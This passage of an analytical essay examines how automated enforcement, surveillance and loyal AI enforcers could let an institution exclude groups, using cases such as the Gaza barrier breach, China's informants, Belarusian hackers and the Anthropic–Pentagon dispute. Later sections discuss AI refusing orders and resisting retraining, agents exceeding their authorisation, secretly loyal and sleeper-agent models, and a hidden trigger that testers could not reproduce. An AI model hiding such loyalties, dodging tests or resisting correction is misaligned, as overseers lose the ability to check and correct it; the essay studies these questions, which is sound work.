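- **Arrest.** A drone can follow a suspect, but somebody has to restrain a struggling person without killing them. When Russian soldiers reportedly surrendered to Ukrainian robots in July 2025, a drone guided them to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner.
- **Searching buildings.** Police send robots and drones into a house to see whether it is safe. Officers then open the cupboards, question the residents and carry away the papers.
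- **Holding ground.** A gun can stop people from crossing a field. It can't run a checkpoint where most people have a right to pass.
- **Repair and resupply.** The robot that held its position for 45 days needed someone to reload it every other day, and a single drone in the air often has a crew of several people on the ground.

A government can avoid some of this work by freezing people's bank accounts, as Georgia's did, or blocking them from travelling, as officials in Henan did, instead of arresting them. Keeping people out of an area is also easier than governing them inside it, because a machine that stops everyone doesn't have to tell people apart. Automated enforcement is therefore best suited to barriers, and Israel had built one of the most advanced in the world around Gaza.

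### The Gaza barrier, 7 October 2023

Israel finished the barrier along its border with Gaza in December 2021. It ran for about 65 kilometres, with a six-metre steel fence above a concrete wall that extended underground and contained sensors to detect tunnels. Radar and cameras covered the approaches. Some of the towers had machine guns that soldiers fired by remote control from operations rooms, so the barrier was only partly automated. Most of the soldiers who watched the screens were unarmed young women doing their military service.

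Early on 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, fired thousands of rockets, which sent many soldiers into shelters. Small drones dropped explosives on communication towers, cameras and remotely operated guns, and snipers shot at other cameras. In many places the operators could no longer see the fence or fire the guns. The attackers then opened dozens of gaps with explosives and bulldozers, and several thousand people crossed. They overran the base at Nahal Oz, where many of the observers worked, and killed 53 soldiers there. About 1,200 people died in the attack, most of them civilians, and the attackers took 251 hostages.

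Few troops were close enough to help, because the army had moved some forces to the West Bank and other soldiers were at home for a Jewish holiday. The barrier had made a small garrison look sufficient. After the attackers disabled the barrier, reinforcements took hours to reach some of the villages.

The army published the results of its own inquiries in February 2025. It concluded that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians and that for years it had wrongly believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. It had planned for raids at a few points, not a mass assault along the whole border, and had relied on the barrier and on a warning from intelligence. The following week Shin Bet, the domestic security service, reported that it had known of versions of Hamas's attack plan but had not treated them as a real threat. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers judged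 some of the army's inquiries inadequate. The government resisted calls for an independent state commission throughout 2025.

One reading is that the breach exposed a flaw in automated barriers themselves. A few towers carried the signals for long stretches of fence, so cheap drones could disable many guns at once. Hamas also had almost two years to study a fixed system. Soldiers would have been harder to disable all at once, since each can see and shoot without a network.

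On the other reading, the army made avoidable mistakes. It could have installed backup communications, protected the towers against drones and kept more armed troops nearby. Observers had also reported unusual training near the fence, and more than a year before the attack Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan that included knocking out the cameras and guns with drones. Commanders did not believe these warnings, just as the East German leadership had not believed what it was told in 1989, and better sensors would not have solved that problem.

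The second reading explains more of what happened, because nearly every weakness the attackers used had a known remedy. But the remedies remove part of the reason for building such a barrier, which was to guard the border with fewer soldiers. In the earlier comparison, keeping a full reserve behind the machines raises the excluder's *E*, the cost of enforcement. The better the machines work in ordinary years, the harder it is to justify paying for troops who seem to do nothing. Guns that chose their own targets would have kept firing after the towers fell, until they ran out of ammunition or the drones hit them too. They would also have put everyone near the fence at risk from a software error, even on quiet days.

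The breach did enormous damage to Israel, but it did not win the people behind the barrier any share of power or wealth. Israel responded with a war. By the end of November 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths, without separating fighters from civilians. About nine in ten of Gaza's two million people had to leave their homes, and in August 2025 a UN-backed panel of food security experts confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City. Israel also cancelled the work permits of some 18,000 Gazans who had jobs in Israel. After the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops still held about half of Gaza.

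Most Gazans had no say in the attack, so their losses can't count as the result of a bargaining risk they chose to take. Their case shows that the power to do great damage doesn't necessarily give a group leverage. The comparison between exclusion and settlement implies that an excluder will prefer to settle when *D*, the damage from successful resistance, is much larger. Israel instead spent far more on enforcement, in soldiers as well as machines. An attack on civilians can also make the excluder less willing to accept inclusion, because it comes to see any settlement that lets people move freely as a danger to its own citizens.

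## The insiders a surveillance regime still needs

Even if the guns along the Gaza barrier had fired without human operators, Israel would still have needed people to decide where to aim them, read the intelligence reports and repair the towers. Any of these people could defect, just as a soldier could. The table lists the insiders a regime would still rely on after replacing its guards with machines.

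| Insider | What refusal, leaking or sabotage could do | How easily the excluder could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | Deprive the excluder of what people say away from cameras and phones | Easily one at a time, but not if a whole community stops talking |
| Analysts | Leave a warning out of a report, or leak the watchlist | More easily each year, as software takes over the reading |
| Engineers | Copy a database, let hackers in or shut the system down | Slowly, since few people know any one system well |
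| Administrators | Delay an order, apply it leniently or leak documents | Easily, unless many leave at once |
| Chip and software suppliers | Withhold new chips, models or updates | Easily if a rival will sell, and installed equipment keeps working meanwhile |
| AI systems | Refuse orders or serve somebody else, in every copy at once | Easily if the excluder notices and has another model |

An informant who stops reporting does the regime little harm, but an engineer with the right password can copy every report the informants ever filed. If the regime replaced a million informants with software maintained by a hundred engineers, it would depend on far fewer people, but each of them could do it far more harm.

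### China's informants

In *The Sentinel State* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance depends above all on human labour, despite its reputation for high technology. He pieced his figures together from local government yearbooks. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that China has 9.8 to 15.4 million ordinary informants, or 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, most of them unpaid. The police recruit other informants directly. Chinascope, summarising his work, gives 560,000 "special intelligence personnel" in 2022 and roughly a million police "eyes and ears" in any one year.

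China has nearly as many informants per person as East Germany had, but far fewer full-time secret police. The Stasi employed one officer for every 176 East Germans. *'The Sentinel State'* (Kuo, 2024) reports Pei's estimate that China's domestic security agency, which is separate from the Ministry of State Security, has about 100,000 agents, or one for every 14,000 people. Universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much of the watching instead, often at their own expense.

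In an interview by Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, Pei says ordinary informants mostly report general news about their neighbourhoods. Only about 3% of what they report concerns dissidents, banned religious groups and the like. Officials run short of labour when they want to follow people closely. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target, and the two main watchlists hold 7.3 to 12.7 million people. If all of China's roughly 2 million uniformed police did nothing else, they could form 400,000 such teams, enough to watch about 3% to 5% of the people listed. Pei thinks an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it doubled the number of people worth watching.

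AI can now do a good deal of the analysts' work. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes new Hikvision cameras that let police type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and get the matching clips, so officers no longer have to watch hours of footage. New cameras can also raise an alarm when a crowd forms. Pei complained that the older system followed known people and couldn't infer what anyone else intended, and a crowd alarm helps with that only once strangers have begun to gather.

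Automation has gone further in online censorship. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, found that software deletes banned material within seconds. But from a review of more than 100 job advertisements, they concluded that companies still need people to catch satire, coded language and posts in Uyghur or Tibetan. They expect that need to shrink, and the Chinese government is paying for language models that can read minority languages.

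Informants seem harder to replace than analysts. A neighbour can overhear two people who have left their phones at home, or notice that someone on a watchlist has moved out. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes patents for AI systems that analyse data from cameras and sound sensors along with reports from grid workers, who each watch an assigned neighbourhood. People still supply the reports, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone has built the system. If these systems work, they will probably make informants more valuable, because software could read millions of trivial reports that analysts have no time for.

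### The Belarusian Interior Ministry, 2021

In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a fraudulent presidential election in Belarus, and his police beat protesters and detained more than 30,000 people. Many of the country's software engineers objected, and the Kennan Institute reports that more than 2,500 representatives of IT companies signed a letter against the repression. DFRLab's *Lukashenka’s regime confused about Belarus Cyber Partisans’ activity* (2020) recounts that the founder of one firm raised money for police officers who resigned, and that the authorities searched the firm and made arrests there.

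In the summer of 2021, a group of IT workers called the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, reportedly 10 to 15 experts, broke into the Interior Ministry's databases. Schrijver and Ducheine, in *Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, write that the group took 5.3 million recordings of tapped phone calls. In one, a police colonel tells a subordinate to arrest and beat a group of peaceful protesters, most of them women. Some of the incriminating recordings existed because a ministry department had secretly taped the ministry's own employees, according to a Washington Post article that Charter 97 reposted.

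The hackers also took ten years of emergency calls. Some callers were reporting their colleagues, and CEPA says the calls helped to identify informers. According to DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime*, the hackers said they had also found a database named "Street Riots" with entries on almost 39,000 people, most of whom had joined the protests.

Police officers who changed sides made the hacked material much more useful. *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2022) describes Aliaksandr Azarau, a lieutenant colonel who quit after he heard commanders order attacks on peaceful protesters. He joined ByPol, a group of former officers in exile who helped the hackers authenticate the files. ByPol then used 10 million stolen passport and driving licence photos to build its own facial recognition system, which it runs on videos of police beating protesters and on pictures of suspected spies.

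The leaks embarrassed the government and, according to The Daily Swig's *‘Belarus Cyber-Partisans’ say they gained access to all entries in and out*, helped to justify international sanctions. But there is no sign that they made it less repressive. That November, Belarus's Supreme Court branded the hackers terrorists. The human rights group Viasna counted over 1,400 political prisoners at the end of 2022, more than double the number in the summer of 2021. When the hackers attacked the railways in January 2022 and demanded the release of prisoners, the government refused. CEPA called the group "a thorn, not a mortal threat". The group's spokesperson admitted to The Record, in *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, that it had limited capacity for a real revolution.

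Exposure may even have made some officers more willing to defend Lukashenko. In the model described earlier, officers fight for the ruler if they expect to do badly once the movement wins, and an officer whose voice is on a published recording has good reason to expect that. Other officers may have become more careful about what they order, but nobody has measured either effect.

### The Xinjiang Police Files, 2022

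In May 2022 Adrian Zenz and a group of news organisations published files that an anonymous hacker had taken from police computers in two Xinjiang counties. Earlier leaks were mostly documents. These files also included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees, the youngest 15, and instructions for guards to shoot people who tried to escape. Some Uyghurs abroad found relatives in the photographs. Nobody has publicly identified the hacker, so it is unclear whether an insider helped.

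China's foreign ministry dismissed the files as a smear. In October 2022 the United Nations Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against holding a debate on Xinjiang. The authorities had closed or converted many of the camps by then and moved many detainees into ordinary prisons, but the leak can't have caused the closures, which began around 2019, three years before it. The newest files dated from 2018, four years before the leak, so they came too late for anyone to prevent what they revealed the police had been doing.

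To be effective, a leak has to reach somebody who can pressure the excluder. The Belarusian and Chinese governments controlled their own courts and press, and foreign governments were willing to impose sanctions but little else. Leaks of the same size would probably have been more dangerous to Hungary's government, which faced an election and a European court.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers have more bargaining power than a single leaker because they can withhold something the government wants. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals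 court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which therefore still had access to advanced AI after losing one supplier. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics objected that these limits largely restated existing law.

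Anthropic sued in two courts and has so far won in one. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter. They said the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing security tasks (quoted in ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to an ABC News story that Formosa Deportiva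 reposted.

The court put its ruling on hold, and Anthropic said it might seek further review. Other federal agencies may still use Claude under the decision. If the ruling stands, the next supplier that considers refusing will know it could lose its business with defence contractors as well as the government contract.

Refusal has less effect on a government that can do without the supplier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that bans on ChatGPT accounts used to develop monitoring tools seem to have affected individuals, not institutions. Chinese police have been exploring the domestic model DeepSeek for data analysis and report writing, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. One of the patents that China Media Project found relies on Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, and Meta can't take back a copy already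 running on a police server. Chip makers are in a stronger position because a government has to keep buying chips to expand its system, but the chips it already owns will work for years.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A supplier could also build the refusal into the AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the person giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) bases their proposal on agency law, which assumes that someone acting on another person's behalf still has to obey the law, so that the person in charge can't profit from harm by getting somebody else to do it. A ruler could get round that rule by using an AI agent with no such duty.

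The proposal protects an excluded group only as far as the law does. A law-following AI might have enforced Hungary's Pride ban and Georgia's rules on pavement protests, unless it concluded that a constitution or treaty overrode them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises another problem, which is that lawmakers wrote existing laws with people in mind. An act that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when AI does it very fast and on a huge scale. For example, a law that lets a police officer glance at faces in a crowd may not forbid software from recording every face in the country.

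The main objection to the proposal is that refusal weakens human control. An AI that can refuse has to judge what is unlawful, and it will sometimes be wrong. A police force might give its AI 100,000 orders a year, 100 of them unlawful. If the AI refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will refuse 99 orders correctly and about 100 by mistake. A mistaken refusal during a hostage rescue could cost lives.

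How serious the objection is depends on what the AI does after refusing. If it stops work and lets people switch it off or retrain it, they keep control, but a ruler can retrain it until it obeys. If it resists being changed, the ruler can't make it obey, but an engineer can't fix a genuine fault either. Giving an independent court or parliament a veto over retraining would avoid this choice, but many excluded groups live in countries without such bodies.

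### Secret loyalties and unreliable agents

A developer might also give an AI what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, so that it appears to obey its customer but serves the developer. In Forethought's scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, until secretly loyal systems control an army's robots. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought recommends that auditors examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

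The ruler faces the guardianship dilemma with an AI company instead of a general. The appeals court accepted a milder version of the same fear about Anthropic, although Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. A secret loyalty to the developer could cause the ruler to lose power, but it would help the excluded group only if the developer happened to want the group included.

AI can also disobey without anyone planning it. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authorisation, in some cases by breaking into outside organisations' computers during tests. These incidents are evidence that developers can't yet fully control their most capable agents, but not that the agents would side with people their controller wants to exclude.

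Soldiers and officials are more likely to refuse an order when it is especially cruel, but an unreliable machine's faults don't depend on what it has been ordered to do. If a police drone mishandles one order in 100 at random, it may let a wanted protester go one day and injure a bystander the next. Faults may also occur in every copy of the same software at once. These risks give a cautious ruler a reason to keep human supervisors and backup forces, which raises his enforcement costs, but protesters can't plan around unpredictable faults.

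### Who watches the watchers

An excluder worried that insiders will defect can use AI to monitor them, which would make it much easier to find an official who quietly spares people. Shanghai's prosecutors already have a system of this kind. Ryan and colleagues report that if the software recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. In The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, an iFlytek representative suggests that the company's software could also monitor police officers for misconduct.

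Monitoring insiders also creates new secrets for a leaker to steal, as the Belarusian ministry discovered. The system still needs people to run it, and those who can change what the software reports can hide their own disloyalty or fabricate evidence of someone else's. A ruler who can't read code could have two teams check each other, each using AI from a different supplier. That works unless the teams conspire, and he would need a trusted third party to tell him if they had. Pei says in his China Leadership Monitor interview that only regime insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule today. Replacing most insiders with AI would make a ruler more dependent on the few who remained, unless somebody finds a way to make AI reliably loyal.

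The excluded group would probably gain little from the regime's remaining dependence on insiders. If one insider in 1,000 would take a serious risk to help the group, a system with ten million insiders contains about 10,000 such people. A system with 100 insiders has only about a 10% chance of containing even one, and the ruler can choose people who have no relatives or friends in the group. An insider who did turn on the ruler would more likely want to take his place than to end the group's exclusion.

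## What changes if every enforcer is a loyal AI

A ruler whose AI never turned on him could do without most of the remaining insiders. *AGI and Lock-in* examines this limiting case, in which a dominant institution's enforcers are loyal AI systems, meaning that they reliably pursue their controller's goals even when nobody is checking.

### The argument step by step

1. The institution is so strong that nobody can defeat it in open conflict.
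2. It can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, each able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.
3. It gives these systems every job it depends on, from commanding the army to generating electricity.
4. Nobody else can then harm it by refusing to work or fight, because it never relied on them.
5. Anyone who wants to harm it has to do something, and it has enough loyal systems to watch everyone who might.

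Automating all the essential work removes the leverage that the Gdańsk shipyard workers had in 1980.

The watchers don't have to be perfect, because a serious attempt to bring down the institution would probably take many steps, some of them obviously dangerous. Suppose a plot takes ten steps and the watchers miss each step half the time. If the misses are independent, the plot stays hidden about once in 1,000 attempts. But an attack that takes only one step goes undetected half the time. Imperfect surveillance is therefore much more effective against conspiracies than against a sudden attack by one person.

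The argument is only about whether such an institution is feasible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that it could prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting.

The conclusion that nobody could overthrow the institution doesn't imply that nobody could hurt it. A dominant institution might survive a hugely damaging attack because it can keep copies of everything important in many places. But it might still prefer a settlement to the risk of another attack.

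### What a watcher for every person would cost

To show that constant surveillance is affordable, *AGI and Lock-in* uses a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for renting eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, running one AI watcher for all 8,760 hours of a year would cost $87,600. The table shows yearly totals at this price and at lower ones.

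| Price per hour | One person | 10 million people | Everyone alive (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (2022) | $87,600 | $876 billion | $701 trillion |
| $5 | $43,800 | $438 billion | $350 trillion |
| $1 | $8,760 | $88 billion | $70 trillion |
| $0.10 | $876 | $8.8 billion | $7 trillion |

At the 2022 price, watching everyone alive would cost about six times the world's annual output. If the price fell a hundredfold, as in the bottom row, it would cost around 6% of that output. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. If that trend continued after 2022, the same computing would cost between about $1 and $5 an hour in 2026. These figures are extrapolations, not market prices, and heavy demand for AI chips may have kept rental prices higher.

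It takes about five full-time employees to watch someone around the clock, so $87,600 would also pay for five human guards earning about $17,500 each. In many countries, human guards would have been cheaper in 2022. The price matters to an excluded group because it is part of *E*, the cost of enforcement. If the group would settle for $20,000 a year per member, a watcher at $87,600 would cost the excluder more than four times as much as the settlement, while one at $876 would cost less than a twentieth as much.

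These figures cover only the rent for computing, not the cameras and microphones that a watcher needs, or the machines that would arrest people, guard them and repair the equipment. Nobody knows whether an AI with the computing power of a brain could do everything a person can. There might also be too few chips, at any price. In 2022 there were only enough for a few million watchers. Ten million would need 80 million A100s, which would draw about 32 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors.

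The excluder could save money by using a simple program to pick out suspicious moments and having the expensive AI watch only those. If the program picked out 1% of each person's time, the cost of the expensive AI would fall a hundredfold, even if chip prices stayed the same. But a plotter who learned what the simple program ignores could hide from both.

### Weapons, escape and ideas

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance than this. They suggest, more speculatively, that it would need to control only military capability, escape and possibly the spread of some ideas.

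To threaten the AI militarily, opponents would have to either build a force strong enough to hold territory against it, which it would easily detect, or destroy its copies all over the world at once. Destroying the copies would probably take weapons of mass destruction. Any society has to guard against those to survive, so some of the surveillance would exist even without an excluded group.

People who left the institution's reach could build a rival power elsewhere, so it would have to stop them from leaving. Once it governs the whole Earth, that means keeping them out of space. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that settling space could become possible surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small craft at close to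 the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A single craft would need only a tiny fraction of that energy. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first might keep them indefinitely.

Escaping to other star systems doesn't offer an excluded group much hope. The spacecraft MacAskill describes would carry an AI and tiny robots that build an industry on arrival, so an AI acting for the group might escape while its members stayed behind. The group would also have to launch before the institution claimed the accessible star systems itself.

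If every enforcer were a loyal AI, controlling ideas would probably be the least important form of control. Today's authoritarian governments censor people partly because discontent can spread to soldiers and officials. Complaints can't endanger an institution whose enforcers are loyal machines, so an excluded group might have free speech but no power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for an exception if some information could make the AI systems disloyal, though they think this is unlikely. The institution might also suppress research that could produce better AI than its own.

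### The cybersecurity exception

Keeping many copies protects the institution from earthquakes and power failures, but not from a flaw that all the copies share. Suppose it has three backup control systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same year once in a million years on average. If all three run the same software, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of breaking into it, the institution could lose all three once in 100 years on average. The chance of at least one breach in a century would be about 63%.

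*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this problem but does not resolve it. The institution could run several kinds of software and keep some backups offline, but it would then have more systems to check for loyalty, and the offline machines would respond more slowly. AI could also find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in the long run.

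People under constant surveillance would struggle to find such a flaw, while a rival government or an AI company would have a better chance. Hadshar warns in a profile for 80,000 Hours that a country or company with a strong lead in hacking might disable many military AI systems at once, or use them to stage a coup. The excluded group might gain nothing from either.

### Which earlier objections survive

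If the premises hold, insider defection is no longer an objection, because no AI system would refuse orders as Xu Qinxian did in 1989, when he was told to lead his troops into Beijing. But the AI systems' loyalty is an unproven premise of the argument.

Evasion would become much harder, since a balaclava does little to hide someone who has been tracked from his front door. People could still act on impulse or in places without sensors, but planning with others would be very dangerous. A crowd could still form without warning if enough people lost their fear on the same day, but surprise would matter less against enforcers who never change sides.

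Loyal AI enforcers would still make errors. If each of 10 million watchers raised one false alarm a year, the institution would have about 27,000 to deal with every day. It could have a second AI examine each case before a robot acted, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats would remain, and innocent members of the excluded group would suffer most of the harm.

The dictator's dilemma would change more. A loyal AI has no career to protect, so it could tell a ruler what frightened officials would not. The ruler might still ignore it, as Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. He could avoid some of these mistakes by letting the AI act without his approval, but he would give up some control. People would still hide their opinions, but that would matter less to a ruler who doesn't need their support and whose AI can see what they do.

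### Can anyone check that an AI is loyal?

An institution can test an AI in ways it can't test a general. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests running many copies of the AI through simulated crises, including some in which it could betray its controller, and examining its internal computations for signs of deception. Testers at least as capable as the AI would know how it might recognise a test and could remove the clues.

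Some situations are easy for an AI to recognise but almost impossible for testers to create. Suppose an AI turns disloyal only when someone sends it the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. The AI can check them with one multiplication, but the testers have no practical way to find them, so they couldn't trigger the betrayal. They might still detect the disloyalty by inspecting the AI's computations, if they understood them well enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build AI it understands that well.

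The AI enforcers would also have to stay loyal, even though they would need to learn new things to do their jobs and learning might change their goals. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier version, have an unchanged original judge difficult cases, or let several copies vote. If these measures failed, it could stop technological and social change almost entirely, so that its AI systems rarely met anything new. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain about loyalty than about the rest of their argument, though they know of no convincing reason why stable loyalty would be impossible.

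I think the weakest point is that an institution may need loyal AI before it is dominant enough to use the safest ways of making it. A dominant institution can test for years and use less capable systems, because no competitor will overtake it. A government still fighting for dominance can't wait that long, and its AI has to be good enough to beat its rivals' AI. The AI agents that exceeded their authorisation in 2026 came from companies under this kind of competitive pressure.

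The excluded group wouldn't necessarily benefit if the AI enforcers were disloyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if nobody solves this problem and people keep building more capable AI, disloyal AI systems will probably end up ruling. Those systems would then exclude the group, and they might exclude its former rulers too.

### AI in the hands of the excluded

The cost calculation assumes that only people need watching. If each member of a group of 10 million ran ten AI agents, the institution would have 110 million people and agents to watch. At ten cents an hour for each watcher, this would cost about $96 billion a year instead of $8.8 billion.

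The agents' ability might be a bigger problem than their number. A watcher may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing, or why. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that the institution might need to have the most advanced AI, which it could ensure by banning anything better. It would probably enforce a ban by controlling chips, since training an advanced model takes large data centres that are hard to hide. But running a copied model can take far fewer chips.

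An excluded group with good AI could look for security flaws, plan without human go-betweens and design weapons. The institution could use a far larger AI workforce to look for the same flaws, but it would have to fix every serious one, because the group would need to find only one it had missed. Finding such a flaw is probably the group's best remaining chance of doing serious damage, so a cautious institution would confiscate the group's computers early.

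The group might not have such AI. Hadshar writes for 80,000 Hours that competition between companies could give ordinary customers better and better models, which would even out differences in capability. But AI companies already use some models that they don't release, and they might keep the best ones to themselves if those became more dangerous or competition weakened.

The excluded group might also consist of AI systems. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that a state could deny rights to AI systems that deserve moral consideration and use them in ways that make them suffer. If their designers had made them completely loyal, they would be even less able to resist than Hume's creatures, who could at least resent their treatment.

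### Successors and foreign rivals

Bryan Caplan doubts that watching the public is what keeps a totalitarian regime in power. In "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he points out that Stalin and Mao ruled securely until they died, even while millions starved. Their systems softened because later leaders were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices needed to maintain them. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and some lost faith. A regime can cut itself off from the outside world, but it then falls behind its rivals. Caplan acknowledges that he has few cases to go on and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case.

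On this account, better surveillance adds little, because the danger comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. Loyal AI would add much more. MacAskill describes how a ruler could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of all police and military robots, and keep copies of the original to check that later versions had not drifted. The AI could keep enforcing the constitution after the ruler died. But succession may matter less than Caplan thinks. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, presumably because most lose power in other ways.

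Foreign rivals could give an excluded group refuge, weapons or news from outside. This is why Caplan considers a world government the most dangerous political development. But MacAskill argues that if defence becomes much easier than attack, each power could hold its territory indefinitely. A rival could then take in refugees, but it could not free the people still inside.

### Before dominance is complete

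Caplan and MacAskill disagree about whether anyone could become dominant through AI. Caplan thinks modern communications make it very unlikely that the first country with a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to take over. MacAskill thinks AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a decisive one. The answer depends largely on the speed of progress. A country six months ahead of its rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Caplan was writing in 2008, before anyone had AI that could do much AI research, so he may have underestimated how fast a lead could grow.

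While the contest continues, the leader still needs human engineers, soldiers and taxpayers. An excluded group that expects to lose its leverage therefore has a reason to use it early.

The leader doesn't need a permanent system from the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures its rule for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. After seven such periods it would have ruled for 1,270 years. If each period had a 95% chance of success, it would have about a 70% chance of lasting that long. A government that had a 95% chance of surviving each decade and never improved its odds would have less than a 0.2% chance of lasting as long.

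Over such long periods, a ruler could also change his subjects. MacAskill expects that a dictator with sufficiently advanced technology could design later generations to support him, and would then not need to watch them. Caplan had earlier suggested using drugs and genetic engineering to similar effect, and noted that such a regime might be less violent than earlier ones. Resistance would end because nobody wanted to resist, but this would not apply to the people the regime excluded at the start.

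### What the probability estimates refer to

The published estimates of the chance of stable totalitarianism are hard to compare because they refer to different events. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* puts the chance at "much less than 1%" and says that others have gone as high as 5%. The 5% figure is presumably Caplan's, the only outside estimate in 80,000 Hours' profile on the subject.

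| Source | Estimate | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 5% | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | It emerges within the next 1,000 years |
| 80,000 Hours, profile | 0.3% | Technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, someone tries it, and they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | Roughly the next century |
| 80,000 Hours, *Why Orwell would hate AI* | Much less than 1% | Stable totalitarianism comes about | No period given |

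The 5% and 0.3% estimates are closer than they look, because most of the gap comes from the different lengths of time they cover. Caplan's 5% would be about 0.5% per century if it were spread evenly over ten centuries, though there is no particular reason to spread it evenly.

Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism depends heavily on rival countries. He raises his estimate to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. MacAskill gives no probability of totalitarianism, but he does estimate how much this century's events will settle about the long-run future. He expects the variance in how good that future will be to fall by about a third this century, and he thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

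The last factor in 80,000 Hours' calculation is the closest to the case of loyal AI enforcers. It gives a 5% chance of success once the technology exists and somebody tries to use it. Success there requires defeating every rival, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* starts with an institution that has already defeated them. Such an institution should have a much higher chance than 5% of staying in power.

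## Whether exclusion without resistance would be free of cost

An institution that nobody can overthrow may still lose something by shutting people out. If resistance is hopeless, the expected damage *pD* drops out of the comparison between exclusion and settlement, and machines keep the enforcement cost *E* low. But the institution still forgoes cooperation, *G*. The comparison also omits other losses, such as those from a revolt before the system is finished and the harm surveillance does to everyone living under it.

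### Trade with a group that holds nothing

Groups that want different things can often both gain by trading. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of a future in which most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other galaxies within reach, each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups might also trade because some want resources soon and others can wait, or because some will accept risks that others won't.

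Suppose there are two regions of equal size, one near and one far. The excluder values the near region at 90 and the far one at 10, while the other group values the near region at 10 and the far one at 90. If they divide each region in half, both sides get 50. If the excluder takes the near region and the group takes the far one, both get 90.

But an excluder that can seize both regions gets 100 without a deal. Trade is worth 40 more to it than an even split but 10 less than seizing both, so it will leave the group the far region only if seizing that region would reduce that 100 by more than 10. Forethought acknowledges that any bargain depends on each side's power and on what would happen without an agreement.

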